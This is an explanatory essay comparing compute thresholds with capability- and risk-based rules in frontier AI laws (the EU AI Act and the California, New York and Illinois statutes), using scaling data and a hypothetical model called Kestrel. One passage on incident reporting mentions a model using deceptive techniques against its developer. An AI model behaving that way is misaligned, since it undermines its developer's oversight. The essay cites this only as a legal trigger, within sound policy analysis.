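# Simple thresholds or tailored rules for frontier AI

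## What counts as a simple threshold, and what would a tailored rule look like?

Frontier AI regulation governs frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the companies that build them. The models behind the leading chatbots and coding agents are examples. Since 2023 the European Union, the United States federal government and the states of California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules for such models. All of them used a fixed amount of computation to decide which models to cover. Developers come under the rules if they use more than that amount to train a model, and mostly don't otherwise.

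Such a number is appealing because a developer can work out in advance where it stands, and outsiders have at least some chance of checking. Critics object that computation doesn't measure danger, since a harmless model may be bigger than a dangerous one. They would prefer rules that depend on what each model can do, who can use it and how well its developer has secured it. Central bankers, bank supervisors and legal scholars have argued for decades over a similar choice between a crude rule that anyone can check and a finer one that fits the case.

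### Compute and FLOP

To train a model, a developer runs a large body of data through it on specialised chips and adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

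Current law uses two thresholds, 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26, ten times as many. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pausing would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days, and somewhat longer in practice, because real chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Few companies can afford that. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, puts the number of models above 10^26 at a handful today and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

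Lawmakers count operations because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, though capability does not rise smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on addition and multiplication tests, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, according to *The role of compute thresholds*. The European threshold is 500 times higher. The same article notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, so two people acting in good faith can calculate different totals for the same model.

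A compute threshold, then, is a fixed amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

### The trigger and the duty

Frontier AI laws have a trigger, which determines who is covered, and duties, which are what covered parties must do. In California the basic trigger is a training run above 10^26 operations, and one of the duties is to publish a report on the model by the time it is released. The trigger and the duties can differ in complexity. A legislature can attach pages of requirements to a one-line trigger, or require only a one-page form under a trigger that takes experts a month to apply.

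Much of the dispute over thresholds confuses the trigger with the duties. The objection that compute is a poor measure of danger is about the trigger. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected to the duties when she signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", a problem that a better threshold would not have fixed. The amendment that followed brought the act closer to California's law. It also changed the trigger. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how a revenue test replaced the compute-based test of which developers count as large, while the core duties stayed largely intact.

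Keeping the parts separate also shows how much error a trigger can afford. Let F be the number of harmless models that a trigger covers and c the cost of the duty for each of them. Let M be the number of dangerous models that it misses, and h the expected harm that the duty would have prevented in each. The loss from a badly placed line is then roughly

L = F·c + M·h.

Lowering the threshold raises F and reduces M. If the duty is to file a short report, c is small and a low threshold makes sense even though it covers many harmless models. If the duty is to keep the model off the market, c may be the value of a whole product, and the same threshold looks hard to justify. But h also depends on the duty, because a short report prevents less harm than a ban. So we can't judge whether 10^26 is the right number until we know what happens to a developer that crosses it.

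*The role of compute thresholds* recommends treating the threshold as a filter for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny, and building in a mechanism for updating it. That is a good defence of thresholds that trigger scrutiny, such as testing and reporting, but not of a law under which crossing the threshold decides whether a developer can release its model at all.

### Four kinds of trigger

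Compute is one of four facts that legislators have used, or could use, to decide whom to cover.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as being able to help materially with a serious cyberattack, above which duties or safeguards apply. It is closer to what people fear but harder to establish, because someone has to run tests and decide what the results mean. The EU's AI Act contains one in *Article 51*, published online by the European Commission, which puts a general-purpose model in the strictest class if it has "high impact capabilities", as judged by evaluators with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The 10^25 compute figure appears only in the next paragraph, as grounds for presuming that a model has such capabilities, so the European trigger is, strictly speaking, capability, and compute serves as evidence of it.

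A trigger based on estimated risk also considers how a model is released and used. Two equally capable models can pose quite different risks if one runs on its developer's servers behind identity checks and the other is free for anyone to download. The EU's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, refers to a model's reach in the market and to foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights. Elsewhere, the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by use, without a compute threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and social scoring as forbidden. This is also a way of estimating risk, but it is done once for a whole category of uses instead of for each model.

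The last kind of trigger is the size of the developer, usually measured by revenue. Size indicates very little about any particular model, but this trigger is meant to keep costly duties away from firms that could not afford them. The opening findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, include sparing smaller companies behind the frontier as one aim. However, they also state that models from such companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation might be needed.

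Legislators can join these tests with "and" or with "or", and the choice has large effects. The American states use "and", so the heavier duties fall only on a developer that exceeds both the compute line and a revenue line, and each test narrows the group. The EU uses "or", so a model is covered if its capabilities qualify, which the Commission presumes when compute exceeds 10^25, or if the Commission separately decides to include it.

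### One model under three kinds of rule

A simple rule depends on one or a few facts and leaves little to judgement. A tailored rule's requirements vary with many facts about the model, its developer and its use. Both are rules in the legal sense, because a developer can read beforehand what they require. A standard, by contrast, states a duty in general terms, such as "reasonable care", and a court or regulator decides what it requires when applying it to a case. An early version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate in 2025 and since replaced, used such a standard. It required a testing procedure to evaluate whether a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but left open how much risk was unreasonable.

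A hypothetical case shows how the three can give different results. A company called Saltmarsh has trained a model called Kestrel. The main training run took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and later rounds took another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 8 × 10^25. Saltmarsh had revenues of $300 million last year. In tests, Kestrel finds and exploits software flaws about as well as a professional hacker, but its knowledge of biology is mediocre. Customers can use it only through Saltmarsh's servers, and Saltmarsh checks who they are.

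A simple rule would require any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to pass outside testing before release. Kestrel used 80 per cent of that amount, so Saltmarsh would not have to get it tested. An official would need only Kestrel's training compute to determine this.

A tailored rule might grade models separately on cyber ability, biology and capacity to act without supervision, adjust each grade for how people get access to the model, and prescribe safeguards for each combination. Under this rule, Saltmarsh would have to monitor Kestrel's use for signs of attacks and restrict its most dangerous functions to vetted customers. It would have no obligations on biology, and the identity checks it already runs would count in its favour. This result looks sensible, but reaching it requires test results on three subjects, an agreed way of grading them, reliable information about access, and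 a schedule of safeguards written before Kestrel existed.

Under a standard of reasonable care, nobody can say on release day whether Saltmarsh has complied. Its lawyers will look at what rival developers do and advise some extra testing. If a customer later uses Kestrel to shut down a hospital's network, a court will decide in hindsight whether the testing was enough.

The differences become clearer when the facts change. Suppose Saltmarsh uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP to improve Kestrel's translation. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and under the simple rule Saltmarsh must now undergo the full round of outside testing, even though the model is no better at hacking than before. Its obligations under the tailored rule don't change. Suppose instead that Saltmarsh skips the translation work and puts Kestrel's weights online for anyone to download and alter. Compute stays at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so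 the simple rule still requires nothing. The tailored rule would now require a great deal, and the standard probably would too.

The example makes the tailored rule look better than it is, because it treats Kestrel's hacking ability as a known fact. A regulator would have to find this out, usually from tests that the developer designed and ran. The example also understates the value of standards, which can adapt to dangers that their drafters did not foresee.

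### What the main laws chose

As of October 2026, the five main instruments compare as follows. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Instrument | Compute line | Revenue test | Main duties | When the duties apply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption the provider may rebut; the Commission may also designate models under Annex XIII | None | Notify the Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce systemic risk; report incidents | Since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market | European Commission |
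| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 | None | Report to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Signed 30 October 2023; since revoked | *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | $500 million, for the heavier duties | All covered developers: a report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risks from internal use for the state | Since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
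| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | $500 million, for the heavier duties | Close to California's, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | From 1 January 2027 | New York S. 8828 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | $500 million, for the heavier duties | Close to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Public Act 104-0538 |

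The European threshold is the least automatic of the five, because a tailored inquiry can override it in either direction. The threshold determines whether the provider or the Commission has to justify an exception. A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks, or as soon as it knows that the model will meet it. The European Commission's *Article 52* then lets the provider argue that, "exceptionally", the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines require the provider to base this argument on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the strict class. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold,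 on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. The provider may ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

For providers in that class, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment and mitigation, as well as incident reporting, in addition to the technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content required of every general-purpose provider. Article 55(2), as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets providers comply by relying on a code of practice, meeting a harmonised European standard once one exists, or showing the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The last option is very open-ended. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose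 AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the July 2026 amendment, which postponed other parts of the Act, did not change them.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on entering office, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It was the closest of the five instruments to being simple throughout, since crossing its threshold mainly triggered a duty to report. California's legislature then passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53, signed a year later, as the milder successor.

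The other two states followed California closely. Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, on the grounds that developers deploy their models in all three states. CIO Dive reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two bills on independent assessment of AI models, one of which creates a state registry of auditors.

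In the EU, Kestrel is at eight times the threshold, so Saltmarsh must notify the Commission and either accept the strict classification or argue against it. In California, Kestrel is below the threshold, and Saltmarsh has no duties under SB 53 until the translation work pushes total compute over 10^26 operations. Even then, with $300 million in revenue, Saltmarsh would have only the lighter duties: publishing a basic report with each release, promptly reporting serious incidents, and making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

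### Where the complexity sits

Under the heavier duty in the three state laws, a large developer must write its own framework, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must then apply safeguards based on the results, publish the framework and comply with it. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The company decides what level of any given ability is dangerous. In California, a company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's statute (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations, and Illinois does the same.

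So the legislature sets a simple trigger, and a company that meets it writes its own tailored rule. The company knows its models better than any official does, but an equally important concern is that it can promise little and so have little to breach. The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not remove that weakness. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute's framework and reporting section and on the state of its internal controls, but the act does not direct the auditor to decide whether the developer set its danger thresholds in the right place.

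The same statutes contain every other kind of duty. New York's disclosure requirement is simple in every part. A large developer files its name, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the regulator may fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The ban on misleading statements is a standard, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". The duty to report incidents is easy to meet, because the report can be short and plain, but its trigger is hard to apply. Deciding whether a model used deceptive techniques against its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" takes expert judgement.

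Legislators have mostly settled on combining the two approaches, using a numerical threshold to determine which developers are covered and more complicated rules to determine what those developers must do. They still disagree about how much complexity to allow and whether it belongs in the trigger for coverage or in the duties that follow. Unlike a complicated duty, a complicated trigger may leave developers unsure whether the law applies to them at all.

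### Four tests

Four properties help in comparing the options. One is tightness, which is how closely the measured quantity tracks the outcome the regulator cares about. For a compute threshold, this means how closely FLOP tracks danger. Kestrel's translation training is an example of poor tightness because it raised the FLOP count by more than a third without raising the danger.

Monitorability is how easily outsiders can see whether the developer and the regulator followed a rule. Monetary economists call this transparency. Watching the regulator matters because an agency that weighs twenty facts in private can favour a company or back down without anyone being able to prove it. California has written part of this test into law. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, and must consider whether developers can tell before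 training that the law will cover them, how complex it is to determine this, and whether outsiders can verify it. A department that follows those instructions will find it hard to recommend a capability trigger, however tight, unless testing becomes much easier for outsiders to check.

Credibility is how far others expect an announced rule to be applied. The usual obstacle is time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out once others have acted on it. A government may sincerely threaten to block unsafe models, then prefer to allow one that is finished, popular and backed by a large investment. Developers who foresee this will discount the threat. They cannot observe the regulator's type, meaning how strict or lenient its aims are, so they have to infer it from what the regulator does.

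Robustness is how well a rule performs when the assumptions behind it are wrong. A compute threshold depends on the assumption that capability grows with training compute. The EU's drafters evidently expected that relationship to change, since Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make it necessary. A tailored rule doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does depend on others about which abilities are dangerous, which tests reveal them and which safeguards work, and any of these could also be wrong.

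## How closely does training compute track danger, and can the line be moved?

A compute threshold makes sense only if a regulator can infer something about a model's danger from its training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, break the connection into three links: more compute goes with lower error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They defend compute thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because all three links are loose. The connection also weakens over time. Developers keep learning to get the same capability from less compute, so capable models fall below a fixed threshold, while more and more models exceed it as budgets grow.

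### From compute to danger in three steps

For a language model, the error, or "loss", measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add compute, following curves called scaling laws. This is the firmest of the links, but Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, finds weaknesses in it. Researchers have had trouble reproducing some of the curves, and many rest on fewer than 100 models because each data point means paying to train another model. A new architecture can also shift the whole curve.

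Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability. A model that predicts text slightly better may or may not have learned to write a working exploit. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these tasks even larger models did better again. They also mention abilities that seem to appear suddenly, partly because many tests accept only an exactly right answer and so hide gradual improvement. Hooker notes that code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have developed much more erratically.

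Averages behave better than single skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges results from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one capability score for each model, and relates the score to compute by

S = k · ln(T) + b.

S is the score, T is the training compute, k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b represents the quality of the training method. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to the score. The European and American thresholds also differ by a factor of ten. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so moving from one threshold to the other adds less to the score than the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

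But a single score can hide differences in the specific abilities a regulator most wants to know about. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that also involves images. Two models with the same compute and overall score may therefore differ a good deal in their ability at hacking or biology.

The link from capability to risk is the loosest. According to Heim and Koessler, risk also depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many malicious people have the means to use it, and how well a society copes with attacks and failures. A FLOP count measures none of these factors, nor does it measure safety work on the model itself. Hooker points out that a compute threshold would treat two models trained with equal compute alike, even if only one had learned to refuse dangerous requests. Heim and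 Koessler don't quantify the link from capability to risk, and it's hard to see how they could have with so little historical data on harm from general-purpose models.

### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute only as a first filter. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take in advance, and outsiders such as cloud companies can help to confirm the figure. A developer that cuts compute to escape the rules also gets a weaker model, as long as its methods stay the same. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. At optimistic rental prices for chips, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

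Heim and Koessler therefore argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. Crossing a compute threshold can justify requiring a developer to notify the government, test the model and take some security precautions, which the developer may drop if the tests find little danger. Test results should then determine which lasting safeguards the model needs. They point to similar filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Both analogies make compute seem a slightly better measure of danger than it is, because a contaminant does the damage itself and a platform's reach is part of the reason to worry about it, whereas compute is only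 one input to a model.

Hooker concluded that the thresholds of the time were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence was that small models often outperformed large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best average score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 per cent to about 77 per cent in two years. She added that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. The US executive order's separate threshold for biological models, 10^23, had already worked poorly, because one model exceeded it sixfold without any clear sign of being more dangerous than its predecessors.

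The complaint about unexplained numbers is valid. The comparisons of model size are weaker evidence than they seem, because a small model trained on a lot of data can use more FLOP than a large one trained on little. A compute threshold also doesn't have to rank every pair of models correctly, as long as the most dangerous ones end up above it. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the online AI publication Transformer, made this argument. It conceded that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but said the frontier language models had consistently been those with the most compute.

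California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he framed the choice as whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or "whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Transformer replied that evaluating actual risks instead would require expensive tests on thousands of models that foreseeably pose no threat, and that start-ups would be least able to afford them.

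Newsom's objection is stronger when the law imposes heavier duties. SB 53, the milder bill he signed a year later, is fairly close to what Heim and Koessler had recommended.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Transformer's premise that the best models are the ones with the most compute did not hold for long. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further to make it useful. Since about September 2024, post-training has included large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. The resulting models are called reasoning models because they work through a problem at length before answering.

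*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that developers had until then typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The new techniques let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of post-training on top of $20 million of pre-training could now match what had taken $200 million of pre-training. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is rough and varies by benchmark.

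OpenAI used this to build GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and had neither the time nor the spare compute to apply the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training if it had followed the pattern of earlier releases. The compute figures are outsiders' estimates, but the scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* support the same conclusion, with even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, slightly ahead of GPT-4.5.

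The scaling laws still seem to hold. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how much ability extra pre-training adds, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months and so presumably trained by similar methods. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, was on or above that trend. But other ways of improving ability had come to need much less compute. This is awkward for regulators, because a compute threshold applies the same limit to models built by different methods. A threshold set between the training compute of GPT-5 and that of GPT-4.5 would have covered GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and missed GPT-5.

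Some of Heim and Koessler's advice is now out of date as a result. They told regulators to count only pre-training compute, since later fine-tuning usually came to around 1 per cent of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to 100 per cent in eight months if pre-training stayed constant. The recitals to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, include fine-tuning in the total. Heim and Koessler also suggested lowering a threshold by a factor of about ten to allow for better post-training, but reasoning techniques would have used up that whole margin at once.

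Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering. A reasoning model does better when it has longer to think, and whoever runs it decides how long it gets. Its training compute stays the same however long it thinks. In his 2025 essay *A Moving Target*, Leicht counts this among several cases where the drafters of the AI Act wrote rules for the technology of the day, which then changed. He thinks SB 1047's compute thresholds would have run into the same problem.

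Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, makes it unclear how much compute to count. The small model gains abilities that depend partly on the compute used to train the larger one. The AI Act's recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Epoch AI asks whether the total should also include the larger model's training compute. Suppose the larger model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one 5 × 10^24. The small model is far above the European threshold if the larger model's training compute is included, but may be below it if not.

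Training compute could become a better guide to danger again. Epoch AI expected the savings from post-training to run out within a year or so, once post-training made up a large share of the budget. It predicted that GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released, would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. AI companies are also spending more on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. That spending includes experiments and serving customers, so it doesn't show how large any one training run was.

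### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If it improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability after t years is

T(t) = T(0) / g^t.

If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train can be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24. If it falls sixfold each year, the figure is about 2.8 × 10^23. Kestrel, the hypothetical model with strong hacking skills, took 8 × 10^25 FLOP. At the slower rate, a rival could match it after two years with 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European line and far under the American one. The rival would have no duties as a frontier developer anywhere unless the European Commission singled out its model.

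Many estimates of g lie near three. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches about three by taking the fall in the price of running open models, which anyone can download, and dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, so it falls by a factor of 2.8 to 4 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, from a 2024 study. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* finds most measurements between 2.5 and 3.5, though its author's guess is 6.3.

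Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of 6× per year, or 9× when counting only the models with the most efficient methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a far higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, in which the compute needed for a given ability halves every two months.

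| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years to match a 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^23 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 2.8 × 10^23 (10^25 to 4 × 10^21) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient methods | 9 times (range 3 to 40) | 1.2 × 10^23 (1.1 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^21) |
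| MIRI | 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The last column is calculated from the middle one. After two years, the results for gains of two times and 60 times a year differ by a factor of 900.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's analysis identifies the least compute anyone has used so far to reach each level of ability. This is close to what a regulator wants to know about imitators. But developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, so the method probably overstates progress in real ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models, and its estimate is very sensitive to the slope k. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply a gain of 20 times a year, while the two older generations imply gains of only four and five times.

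Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Almost all of it points to fast improvement, but it rests on limited observational data and doubtful statistical assumptions. Relaxing some of those assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Better training data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms.

Hardware improves too, but more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a gain of about 1.3 times a year in the computation that a dollar buys. This lets more people afford a model of 10^25 FLOP, though it doesn't make the model more dangerous. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, the hardware gain makes a given ability 3.9 times cheaper each year. A model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $4.6 million to match two years later.

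Developers often have the least control over the models that fall below the compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a personal computer trail frontier models by less than a year. It concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, within a year.

### More models above the line

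While efficiency lets capable models fall below a fixed threshold, spending pushes others over it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about five times a year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated what that kind of growth would do to the number of models covered. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. Their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals, were these:

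| Year | Above 10^25, total by year's end | Above 10^26, total by year's end | Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning ran the method on past years, the real counts from 2020 to 2023 all fell inside its intervals, sometimes near the edge. In April 2025 there were about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. The forecasts are not counts of the models the law will cover. For example, some of the models will never be on sale in Europe, and companies that modify other firms' models may also come under the rules. The database behind the forecasts also omits less prominent models, which biases the median forecasts downwards.

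The forecast for 10^26 may still turn out too high. Its low end is 12 models above that line by the end of the year, while Crowell & Moring's briefing on the 2026 Illinois law mentions a handful. "A handful" is a loose description, and developers don't always disclose their compute. But a shortfall would be consistent with Epoch AI's finding that developers focused for a while on post-training smaller models.

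If the threshold stays fixed, the two drifts increase different terms in the loss formula. Rising budgets increase F, the harmless models covered, and better methods increase M, the dangerous ones missed, so both terms can add to the loss at once. Moving the threshold normally reduces one term but increases the other. After both drifts, lowering it would catch more of the dangerous models but also cover a great many more harmless ones, and raising it would do the reverse.

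### Ways of moving the line

Current law provides for periodic revision. The Commission updates the European threshold under Article 51(3) by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the number is supposed "to reflect the state of the art". Algorithmic improvements, which the article lists among the grounds for an update, are a reason to lower the number. But Heim and Koessler point out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and so seems to aim at a moving frontier, which is a reason to raise it. The Act leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall, as does California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53.

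Revision can make the threshold track danger more closely than any formula can, because officials can use whatever they have learned, including test results. If models just above the line keep proving harmless, officials can raise it. But revision makes the rule less predictable, since a developer planning a run that will finish after the next review cannot know which threshold will apply. Outsiders can easily read the new number but may find it hard to check the judgement behind it. Reviews also lag behind technical progress. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a sixth between annual reviews. Heim and Koessler thought officials should review the US executive order's threshold at least every couple of months.

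Indexing replaces that judgement with a published formula. Hooker mentions that the US government adjusts a dollar limit in consumer credit law each year using a price index. A legislature could likewise start with a threshold of 10^25 and divide it by three each year, so any developer could work out the 2029 threshold today. But the analogy with prices is weak in one important respect, because statisticians measure consumer prices directly and by agreed methods, and there is no comparable measure of algorithmic efficiency.

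An imperfect index can still track ability better than a fixed line. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year and the formula assumes threefold. After three years, the indexed line is eight times too high for the ability it was meant to track, while a fixed line would be 216 times too high. But if efficiency hardly improves, which is the bottom of the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the indexed line ends up 27 times too low, at 3.7 × 10^23, and covers many ordinary models. Kumar and Manning's data for 2023 already show 54 models above 10^23, against four above 10^25. A legislature more concerned with keeping the number of covered firms small could raise the line each year instead, say fivefold to match the growth of the largest training runs. It would have to decide openly whether to follow a fixed ability or the frontier, a choice that Article 51(3) lets the Commission put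 off.

A relative line follows the frontier without any forecast. In one version that Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months and covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. This would cover about 15 new models a year, as the last column of their table shows, which makes the regulator's workload much easier to plan.

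A line set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute tracks danger closely if the danger comes from being first to an ability, since new abilities tend to appear at the frontier, but only loosely if it comes from the ability itself. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The line is then 5 × 10^25, and Kestrel, at 8 × 10^25, is covered. If another company trains a model with 2 × 10^27, the line rises to 2 × 10^26, and a new model identical to Kestrel is not covered, though it hacks just as well. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay, objects that such a line would cover only the largest firms, which it says already test their models seriously, while smaller firms reach the same abilities soon afterwards.

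Duties also become harder to predict, because each developer's depend on what its competitors do, and competitors may not publish their compute figures. The largest model is not always the best, so a big, mediocre one could raise the threshold for everyone. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly outperform rival companies' best models.

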